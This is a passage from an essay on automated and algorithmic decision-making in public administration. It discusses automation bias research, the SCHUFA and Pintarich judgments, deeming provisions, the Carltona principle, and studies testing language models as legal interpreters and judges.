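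Experiments give a more complicated picture than the Polish figure. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice despite warning signs from other sources, and selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. In three studies in the Netherlands, participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from a human expert.

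In the first study, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the human expert. A second study, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third study, 1,345 civil servants showed no automation bias and were no more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm.

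These studies show that people do not necessarily defer to a computer just because it is a computer, but not that people are good at catching its mistakes, because participants could have relied too much on the algorithm and the expert equally. Participants also made hypothetical decisions, without the pressures that might explain the Polish figure, such as a waiting room full of claimants or a manager who counts how often they disagree with the system. In Australia, the department's plan to monitor overrides would create this kind of pressure, even with its promise of a "supportive and educational approach".

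Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is also encouraging. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer gives them a risk score. A technical fault caused it to show some incorrect scores for a time, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. It found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

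The call workers had other information about each report, so they could compare the score with it. Australian assessors would be in a similar position, since they interview the older person themselves. But if an officer in Ms A's scheme saw only an income, "no damage" and a recommended refusal on her screen, she would have no reason to press an override button.

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* is much more pessimistic about oversight as a safeguard. He examined 41 policies from governments and other bodies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. He argued that the research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies require. People often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. The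 policies can also make things worse by reassuring the public about a tool the agency should not have adopted, while the person at the end of the process takes the blame for errors.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. This order is sensible for new tools but gives less guidance about one already in use, such as Australia's, where the immediate choice is whether assessors can correct a result imperfectly or not at all. For a person with a rapidly worsening disease, imperfect correction is plainly better.

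Having the power to override a result is different from exercising judgment. A clerk who accepts 994 of every 1,000 profiles may have considered all of them carefully or none of them. An Australian assessor has no authority over the funding level, but she uses judgment when she decides how to describe a person's pain. To tell whether someone judged a particular result, we have to ask what she knew about the case beyond the output, whether she had time to consider it, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed.

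### When the law counts a person as involved

A version of this question arises in European data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An agency might try to avoid the restriction by having a person approve each result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited one form of this arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. After a bank received a poor score for a woman and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score.

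SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score properly, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank could say that it did not know how the score worked. The referring German court had noted that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

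This reasoning depends on what determines the result, whatever the last person in the process is called. EU law does not apply to Australian aged care, but the official there who approves a funding level does more than draw strongly on the algorithm's result, because she has to adopt it. A Polish clerk had authority to depart from the profile, but a court that knew about the 0.58 per cent might well have treated the profile as the decision.

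*SCHUFA* does not define how much reliance is too much. If officials changed 5 per cent of results, an agency could argue that they were considering each one, but the figure alone wouldn't prove it, for the same reason that the Polish figure doesn't prove the opposite. In *SCHUFA*, the bank also received the score from outside and had not written the answers from which SCHUFA calculated it. The judgment is therefore less helpful about Ontario's caseworkers, who influenced the result before the software produced it.

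Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

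The Act is otherwise more permissive than the European law it replaced. An organisation may now make many significant decisions by computer alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health information. Ms A's oxygen equipment reveals something about her health, so a British agency that considered it would have to meet those conditions or involve a person meaningfully. An agency that looked only at her income and the building would make a worse decision but might avoid the stricter conditions.

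The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, tells organisations that human involvement must be active rather than token. A person should review the result before it is applied, and should have the authority and competence to change it. France's Defender of Rights similarly says that human control must be concrete and significant, according to Social Mag. By this standard, an assessor who is not allowed to change the funding level would probably not count as meaningfully involved in deciding it, however much skill went into her answers.

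This may undervalue her part. If the result follows automatically when Ms A's officer enters "uninhabitable", her choice of that word has in effect decided the claim. But, like a housing inspector, she may not know what result her entry will produce. Under the British guidance, her involvement would be meaningful only if she saw the proposed refusal together with the facts about the oxygen and was free to reject it. Even with that freedom, if she had four hundred claims to approve by Friday, the agency would have trouble showing that her involvement was more than token.

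## Statistical and language models that imitate judgment

The encoded rule in Ms A's scheme could not be applied to "lost the use of her home" until somebody had decided what the phrase meant. This seems to support people who want officials to be able to override a program, who usually assume that an official can contribute something no program can. But some programs work from examples instead of definitions. A statistical formula can estimate what an officer would decide, and a language model can also write out reasons. If such a program could do everything a good officer does with Ms A's file, it would be hard to maintain that interpretation cannot be computed. The comparison depends partly on how good officers are, and they disagree with one another more than one might hope.

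### How often assessors agree

Barth, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability*, reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries in which health professionals judged people's capacity for work. On the scales these studies used, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In 16 studies, the professionals worked as they would for an insurer, where the law affects what counts as being unable to work. The median score in these studies was 0.45, and the lowest was slightly below zero. The other seven were research exercises without such legal considerations, and their median was 0.76.

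The legal element may explain the difference, but the two groups of studies differed in other ways, and seven studies is a small number. Barth and colleagues also found that professionals agreed more when they used a standardised instrument, which gives some support to the Australian questionnaire.

Structuring the assessment may not be enough to make experts agree, though. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* describes a later attempt that used a semi-structured interview about the claimant's work and remaining abilities, but the experts' agreement was still low. The paper also separates how well experts distinguish between claimants from whether they give the same claimant the same rating, which people often confuse. Two doctors who rank ten claimants in the same order distinguish them equally well, even if one always rates their capacity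 for work 30 points lower. But a claimant near the threshold would then get a benefit from only one of the doctors.

The best evidence about real decisions comes from the American disability scheme in which Carmen Campbell lost her claim. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2012), Maestas, Mullen and Strand studied about 2.1 million applications from 2005 and 2006, decided by some 8,700 examiners. Within each office, a computer gave most new claims to whichever examiner was available, so chance largely determined whether an applicant got a strict or a lenient examiner.

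All the examiners had the same grid to guide them, but one at the strict end (the 1st percentile) allowed 17 per cent of claims and one at the lenient end (the 99th) allowed 64 per cent. Differences between the claims explained some of this gap, but much variation remained after Maestas and colleagues adjusted for them. They estimated that the first decision depended on the examiner for 60 per cent of applicants. Appeals corrected much of this, but the final outcome still depended on the first examiner for 23 per cent of applicants. That share was 32 per cent for mental disorders and 16 per cent for complaints such as bad backs.

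These percentages count every applicant whom at least one examiner in the office would have treated differently, however unusual that examiner's decisions were. If every claim had gone to the average examiner in its office, only about 2 per cent of applicants would have had a different final result. Maestas and colleagues also point out that a decision can depend on the examiner without being wrong. Where a standard leaves room for reasonable disagreement, both an award and a denial may be lawful.

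Still, this changes what we should expect of a program, because if it often disagrees with a particular officer, her colleagues may too.

### A formula fitted to an officer's decisions

Psychologists have known for decades that a very simple program can imitate a person's judgments and improve on them. The method, called judgmental bootstrapping, is to fit a formula to a person's past judgments and then use the formula in place of the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had each used 11 scores from a personality test to classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, to each clinician's judgments. Although he did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the formulas, the formulas matched those diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians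 did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

An invented example shows how this works. Ms A's officer has scored eight earlier claims for hardship, two from each of four groups. She unknowingly adds 10 points to claims she scores in the morning and subtracts 10 from those she scores late in the day. A panel later scores the same claims, spending a whole day on each.

| Claimant has | Officer's two scores | Formula | Panel |
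|---|---|---|---|
| Neither illness nor children | 30, 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Children only | 50, 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Serious illness only | 70, 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Both | 90, 70 | 80 | 85 |

The linear formula that best fits the officer's scores starts at 20, adds 40 for a serious illness and adds 20 for children. Her scores differ from the panel's by 10 points on average, while the formula's differ by 5, even though it was fitted without the panel's scores. The formula keeps the weight she usually gives each factor but leaves out the effect of the time of day. If the pass mark is 60, she refuses one of the two seriously ill claimants without children, while the formula passes both.

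In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that giving every factor equal weight predicted the diagnoses of Goldberg's patients better than the formulas fitted to the clinicians. Random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, provided each had the right sign. The formulas' success therefore came mostly from including the factors that mattered, which people are good at identifying, and adding them up consistently, which people do badly, rather than from any subtle wisdom in how the clinicians weighed the scores.

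For ordinary claims, this is fairly good evidence that weighing hardship doesn't require anything a computer cannot supply. From the outside, the officer's weighing looks like a sum with some noise added, and the sum performs better without the noise.

### What a prediction leaves open

Goldberg's patients had diagnoses that did not depend on the clinicians' guesses, so he could say that the formulas did better. A judgment of hardship has no independent answer to check it against. The panel in the example is more people making the same judgment with more time. If they disagreed with the officer about whether children matter, no later event would show who was right.

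The difficulty is worse for "lost the use of her home". Suppose every claimant in the office's files had a fire or a flood that damaged the building and made it unsafe to live in. The files then fit the narrow and wide readings of the phrase equally well. Kripke's sceptic raises the same kind of doubt, but here it is a practical one. A formula with a column for structural damage will score Ms A low, and one with a column for whether the claimant can safely live at home will score her high, though both predict the old decisions perfectly. The person who chose the column has interpreted the phrase, much as the three programmers did when they wrote their definitions.

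More data would not necessarily help. If the office had turned away twenty people with intact but unlivable flats, a formula fitted to those cases would correctly predict the twenty-first refusal, but the prediction would be useless to a tribunal that had to decide whether the refusals were lawful. Such a prediction is valuable to Ms A when an adviser tells her that the office will probably say no, but it does not help an officer work out what "use" means.

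Prediction can therefore be quite safe when an agency uses it for something other than the decision. Maestas and colleagues mention that since 2007 the American disability agency has used a predictive model to pick out claims that are very likely to succeed and whose evidence is easy to get, so that staff can deal with them quickly. A deserving claimant whom the model misses can still go through the ordinary process.

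### Language models as judges

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. When it runs, it multiplies and adds numbers by a fixed procedure, so it computes in the same sense as the line that compares 412 with 450. It may pick at random among likely words, but this is no more a choice than the throw of a die in Turing's machine.

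Nobody has to define `lost_use_of_home` for a language model. An officer can give it the rule, the guidance and Ms A's letter, and the model may produce an argument for the wider reading of "use" based on the scheme's purpose. If the officer asks for the other side, it could produce an equally fluent argument for the narrow reading.

Researchers have begun to test how such models decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, as law students' decisions had, while the judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various instructions, but none made the model behave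 more like the judges.

They then tried GPT-5 on a question that Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had put to 61 federal judges. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the judge has to choose which state's law applies. If the case is in Wyoming, a rule points to the law of the place where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, a standard points to the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people live. Klerman and Spamann explain on the blog Conflict of Laws that critics had predicted open-ended standards like South Dakota's would let judges make biased decisions.

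The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases, which is about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the follow-up, gives these figures for the models:

| Decision maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
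| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. The variation in results within one experiment is already a reason to distrust general statements about what language models can or cannot do with a legal text.

GPT-5's perfect score under the standard is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters had decided in advance which answer the standard required, so they were testing whether it could apply a vaguely worded rule. A judge who departed from the expected answer may have been careless or may have used the latitude that a standard gives her, and the score does not distinguish the two. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* raises another problem, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The Wyoming doctrine is a rule and the South Dakota doctrine is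 a standard, but they also favour different states' laws, so a judge's preference for one state's law could look like a response to the difference between a rule and a standard.

Indifference to sympathy may not be desirable in a benefits office. A war criminal's likeability has no bearing on whether a court followed precedent, but in a claim for exceptional hardship, the details that make an officer feel sorry for the claimant are often the ones the law requires her to consider. The experiments don't show how GPT-4o or GPT-5 would treat such details.

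Posner is not eager to replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students, like the models, are rigidly faithful to legal doctrine, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He attributes the models' rigidity to learning from the "official story" in judicial opinions, where judges say that they follow the law and leave out whatever else moved them. If he is right, a model with access only to published reasons would miss the corrections that experienced judges quietly make. That could be a loss or a gain, because some corrections spare people absurd results, while others probably explain why outcomes vary so much with the judge.

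### Asking a model what a word means

Ms A's officer would be more likely to ask a model about the word "use" than to let it decide the claim. American judges have asked models about the meaning of words. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, though the answer did not decide the case. He later did the same with "physically restrained", in a case about a robber who had threatened somebody with a gun. He reasoned that the models have learned from so much everyday writing that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

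Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes that Waldon and colleagues had earlier shown to 1,338 American speakers of English. In one, a driver's policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his satellite navigation system. Participants could answer that the policy covered the loss, that it did not, or that they couldn't decide. Purushothama and colleagues gave the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 models with public weights, and asked them to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word.

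The models received each question in nine forms. Some changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" for "yes or no", or swapping options A and B. In other forms, the model had to say whether it agreed that the loss was *not* covered. A competent reader should reach the same view of the policy in all nine. The models often did not, and slight changes in format could produce very different conclusions. Their answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and for some models only when the question took a particular form.

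Earlier work had suggested the same with fewer cases. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios used by Hoffman and Arbel, who support the method. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that several models were considerably sensitive to the wording. Waldon and colleagues used two scenarios to show how easily someone could steer a model by editing the question. They also doubt Judge Newsom's reason for trusting the answers, because a model asked what "landscaping" means may be repeating what dictionaries and forum posts say about the word rather than surveying how people use it.

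An agency that relied on a model of this kind would replace one source of arbitrariness with another. Under the American disability scheme, a claimant's result could depend on which decision-maker was free that morning, while with a model it could depend on whether a programmer typed "yes or no" or "no or yes". The agency could use the same wording for every claimant, but claimants would still describe their troubles in their own words. These findings don't establish that a current model with room to reason would be as erratic, because they concern models from 2025 or earlier and Purushothama and colleagues required a one-word answer. An agency should rerun the test with its own rules on whatever model it proposes to use, since results for insurance policies and car accidents are only a rough guide to benefits claims.

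Stable answers would not resolve every objection. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a judge who asks a model for a word's meaning assumes both that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption. But if both readings of "has lost the use of her home" are open to the officer, a model that returned the wider reading every time, however she phrased the question, would hide a choice she needed to know about. The Madrid program for school places avoided this problem by returning both answers with their assumptions. An officer can ask a language model for the best case for each reading, but she then has to choose between them herself.

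She would also have to think about where the answer came from. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape these models. An agency that took its reading of "use" from a commercial model would give the model's supplier some influence over who gets paid, and the reading might change with the next version.

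The tests of ordinary meaning also provide little information about purpose, because the models were instructed to consider only how people understand a word. Fuller would have thought this was the wrong question. Anyone would say that the passenger snoring in the station is asleep, but a model's agreement would not help the judge decide whether to fine him.

### Open to argument

An official who interprets a rule for a claimant also has to listen to her. *British Oxygen* allowed a ministry to have a firm policy if it would hear anyone with something new to say, and hearing someone is pointless if nothing she says could change the result. But a decision maker who adopts whatever argument she heard last has not decided anything. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) proposes a way to measure where a model falls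 between these two failings.

One experiment used 15 recent appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Such disagreement is a reasonable sign that competent lawyers could decide a case either way. Some language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models received the facts with a selection of these arguments and gave judgment. A judging model is too easy to persuade if its decisions follow the better advocate regardless of the case, but the arguments serve no purpose if they never change its decisions.

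This is a better test of interpretation than counting correct answers, since Suttle and Lillis chose questions with no agreed answer. Earlier research they review suggests that larger models, and models that reason before they answer, are harder to persuade, and that models change their answers more readily on subjective questions than on objective ones. That is a worry for a standard like "exceptional hardship". A claimant with a welfare adviser could send a polished letter, while Ms A might write two lines about a machine that will not turn on, and a good officer would see that the two lines matter more. Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, similarly found that models' answers to constitutional questions changed with the prompt and with counterarguments, and concluded that the person who frames the question still makes important choices.

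### Reckoning and judgment

Some people would deny that a future model judges even if it passed all these tests. Such a model would give the same reading however the question was phrased, pick up the mention of oxygen in Ms A's two lines, change its answer in response to good arguments but not merely elegant ones, and write reasons that a tribunal would respect.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives the most developed version of this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do reckoning, meaning calculation and the processing of representations, which they can do extraordinarily well. Judgment, in his sense, is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Someone who judges knows that her records describe a world beyond them, corrects them when they do not match it, and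 cares whether she is right. Smith argues that existing systems do not do this and that the methods behind them are not leading there, though he does not argue that only human beings ever could.

Ms A's officer could see that the entry "no damage" was true but left out what was wrong with the flat. In Smith's view, a model that writes the same observation has only produced a sentence, because it has nothing at stake and doesn't understand flats or breathing. This objection applies even when the model's answer is right, as does Shanker's doubt about whether a machine follows rules.

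That makes Smith's account hard to apply in an office. Officials also vary in how much they care, and the law does not void a careful determination just because the officer who made it was bored. Smith's account is more plausible as a prediction. A system with no commitment to the world beyond its data may do well until the data are misleading, and then produce wrong answers with no sign of doubt. But this failure would eventually appear in the outputs, and an agency could test for it by giving the model files with true but misleading entries.

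Reuben Binns, who studies algorithms and data protection law at Oxford, bases his argument on what the state owes claimants. *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) defends individual justice, the idea that a decision maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. A program that learns from past cases generalises by design, so it can be accurate and treat similar people alike without considering the individual claimant. Binns therefore thinks that only human judgment can serve individual justice, though he recognises that individual justice can conflict with other aims of a fair system, such as consistency.

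This is a strong argument against letting a bootstrapped formula decide alone. The formula treats Ms A as the sum of an illness score and a children score, so nothing else about her can affect the result. The argument is harder to make against a language model, which has no fixed list of columns and can respond to a detail that nobody anticipated. Binns could reply that it does so by using patterns from other people's texts. But the officer also had to learn what matters, and Kant thought that people acquire judgment by working through examples. It is not clear why learning from fifty earlier files should count as attention to the individual when an officer does it and as generalisation when a program does. Perhaps the difference is that an officer can decide that the earlier files are no guide to this one. A model can write that too, which again raises the question of whether it means anything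 by it.

The opposing view is that this question does not need to be settled. On this view, if a model's results and reasons match those of a competent official, including in cases nobody foresaw, then the model has done the interpreting, and any remaining difference between them concerns authority and accountability.

One weakness in this view is its use of the word "reasons". Posner warns that the arguments a model gives may not be what produced its decision. It could write a good paragraph about the purpose of Ms A's scheme when the order of the options had determined its answer. But he says much the same about judges, whose opinions may hide their actual motives. In one respect the model is easier to check, because an agency can delete the mention of oxygen from Ms A's letter, run the claim again and see whether the answer changes. It cannot do this with an officer, who would remember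 the first letter.

Another difficulty is that interpretation means *settling* what a text means, which can mean working out the best reading and being able to defend it. If a model does this reliably, there is little point in denying that a computation has produced that reading, and the claim that no computation ever could already looks doubtful. But settling can also mean making one reading binding in the claimant's case, which no amount of skill can do. By signing the form, even a mediocre officer decides what "lost the use of her home" means for Ms A, which a brilliant law student cannot do by writing an excellent essay on the phrase.

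Some lawyers are already trying to keep interpretation and computation separate in practice. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of judging in which a language model helps write the opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result. This works only if the judge actually reconsiders the draft, and automation bias, where it occurs, would make that less likely.

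Posner would keep a person even for a decision that could go either way, where nobody could show that the person had done better than a model. He said in his lecture that he would want "a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. His reason cannot be accuracy, since neither result would be more accurate than the other. Ms A's intact flat may well be such a case, and if an officer refuses her, she at least has someone to argue with.

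## Who answers for the determination

If Ms A's officer refuses her after reading "use" narrowly, she can ask the officer why, but it would be pointless to ask a program. A computation leaves no choice to whoever carries it out, so we can blame them for doing it wrongly, but not for the result of doing it correctly. The choices are made in the interpretation and the evaluative judgment, so we need to know who made them to find out who should answer for a bad refusal.

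The same line can affect whether there is a determination at all. Lawyers usually assume that a person reaches a decision and then announces it. A computer can produce the announcement when nobody has reached a decision, and in 2018 an Australian court had to rule on the legal effect of such an announcement.

### A letter the tax office disowned

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned tax, but the discretion was much like the one in Ms A's rule. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Under the law, the Commissioner of Taxation "may" do so in certain cases, such as when special circumstances make it fair and reasonable.

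The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could exercise a Deputy Commissioner's powers in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), describes a phone call between Celantano and Pintarich in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

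Celantano entered details into one of the tax office's hundreds of template letters. The computer generated the letter, and it went out on 8 December without him reading it. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date, but the sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

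In February Pintarich's accountant asked about the December letter, and Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request to cancel the interest. The tax office then refused most of the request and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. It later wrote that it had sent the letter in error. In May 2016 it cancelled part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

Pintarich argued the tax office had already exercised its discretion in December 2014 and could not exercise it again. The trial judge thought the letter dealt only with the tax and the interest that would build up before the payment date. On appeal, all three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he still lost two to one.

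Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he had the power to cancel it because he believed an internal policy limited him to $75,000, though his authority in fact had no limit. The two judges took their test from a case about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final, in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

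Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Celantano had the authority to decide and was dealing with the request his office had given him, and nothing warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. He noted that a court's order is still a decision when it fails to express what the judge meant, though the court can correct it. He thought the majority's test described how people usually make decisions, but that automation was turning it into "an artefact of the past".

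Kerr also found it artificial to split the letter in two. The tax office accepted that the letter recorded a real decision to let Pintarich pay by 30 January, but denied that it recorded one about the interest.

The majority's result is odd because the tax office sent a letter in its own name, took the money it had asked for, and then won by showing that its officer had not thought about the interest. If Celantano had briefly considered the request and cancelled the interest for a bad reason, the tax office would have had to argue that his decision was invalid. Kerr's approach would have required the tax office to admit that it had made a decision and explain what was wrong with it. This would not have made every clerical error permanent because, as Kerr noted, Australian law sometimes lets an authority redo an invalid decision, though the tax office had chosen not to rely on this.

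The majority's decision still has some justification. The law lets an official cancel interest only if satisfied about certain matters, and no official had been satisfied about them. More than $300,000 of public money was at stake, and from 11 December the tax office had sent Pintarich statements that still included the interest. He might have done better to argue that the office had made a bargain with him or had led him to rely on its promise. He raised these arguments only on appeal, so the judges refused to consider them, although Kerr thought they might have some merit.

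The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts that such cases will be rare, because agencies are automating more of their work and errors in code or data are likely. She reports that at a Senate hearing a senior tax official agreed that the letter was not a good look and said the office would make sure people could rely on its automatic letters in future.

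Suppose Ms A's agency sends her an automatic letter awarding 1,200 and she buys a battery. If no officer considered her claim, the agency could argue under the majority's test that it never awarded her anything. If the letter had been a refusal, she could use the same test to argue that the agency still had to decide her claim, but she might then have no decision to appeal. The majority conceded that the test might not suit every issue, so a court could well let her appeal anyway.

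### Treating an output as an official's decision

A legislature can avoid this problem with a deeming provision that treats a program's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* is an early example. According to *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, the section lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the Secretary could make under social security law. Each of these decisions "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

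Parliament added the section in 2001, and such provisions are now common. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The 2026 disability insurance provisions also include a deeming provision.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that legislation must expressly authorise a computer program before it can make an administrative decision. The legislation must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility. This is usually a minister or the head of an agency, but the guidance also allows an organisation with its own legal personality, even though that is not a natural person. If Ms A wanted an explanation from such an organisation, someone would still have to give it on the organisation's behalf.

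A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich. Section 6A covers decisions that a program makes under an arrangement, and nobody had arranged for the tax office's letter template to make decisions about interest, so a court could have held that the program had only printed a letter. The provision works best where an agency openly assigns a decision to a program, as Ms A's agency would if it let a program refuse claims.

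Once a deeming provision applies, nobody needs to prove that an official went through a mental process. Ms A would know whose decision to appeal against, and the agency could not disown it. But she would not know whether anyone had considered her claim. The provision also does not make a bad decision lawful.

Under rules introduced into the same Australian Act in 2018, for example, unemployed people can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to look for work. Originally, an official who found that someone had persistently done so without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. In April 2022 Parliament changed this duty into a discretion, so the official also had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. But nobody updated the computer system to match. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance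 Framework* (2025), the system kept cancelling payments automatically and cut off 964 people before the department's Secretary paused these cancellations in July 2024.

The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because the word "may", which also appears in Ms A's rule, required somebody to consider each person. Nobody had done so, and treating the output as an official's decision could not change that.

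Some critics object to automated decisions regardless of who is legally responsible for them. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), by the New Zealand disability organisation CCS Disability Action, criticises a law that has let automated systems decide benefits since 1 July. Parliament passed the law in a single day, without public submissions. A deeming provision would do little to meet the objection to automation, because it changes who counts as having made the decision but not how it is made.

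### Officials, ministers and machines

British ministers rely on the *Carltona* principle, under which the law treats their officials' decisions as their own. Judges developed it without a deeming provision. In the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to the food manufacturer Carltona. The company objected that the Commissioners of Works, who legally held the power, had never considered the matter. Lord Greene rejected the objection in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). He reasoned that Parliament gives ministers more functions than they could perform personally, so officials normally perform them. The minister must answer to Parliament for the officials' decisions, including the choice to give the work to somebody too junior.

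When a minister refuses Ms A in this way, an official has at least read her file. The principle attributes one person's decision to another, whereas a deeming provision can attribute a decision to an official when nobody has considered the case.

There is a reasonable argument for extending the principle to programs. Lord Greene relied on the volume of government work, which has grown enormously since 1943, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. The extension seems harmless for the income limit, since an official who uses a calculator to compare 412 with 450 is still making the decision.

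Treating a program's decision as the minister's is harder to justify when the test is "exceptional hardship". Lord Greene's reasoning depends on officials who exercise their own judgment when they act for a minister. They can tell their superiors that a claim looks odd or explain afterwards why they refused it, and the minister can discipline them. A program that checks for recorded damage does not work in this way.

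For much of social security, the British Parliament has provided that a decision of the Secretary of State may be made either by an officer acting under his authority or by a computer that such an officer is responsible for operating. An officer can be responsible for operating the computer without looking at any claim. The provision suggests that *Carltona* did not already cover programs, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

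Courts sometimes decide that Parliament wanted a minister to consider a matter personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's 1975 convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland, because a junior minister, rather than the Secretary of State, had considered the order that detained him. A program's output would not have been enough either. But few people would expect a minister to decide personally whether Ms A gets 1,200, so attribution is likely to remain the usual arrangement for benefits.

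### Who is to blame for Ms A's refusal

The law can hold a minister or chief executive responsible for a refusal even if that person is not morally to blame. Suppose an encoder defined the loss of a home as either recorded damage to it or a ban on entering it, and a senior official approved the definition. A caseworker then correctly entered "no damage" and "can enter" for Ms A. The system refused her, and she ended up in hospital.

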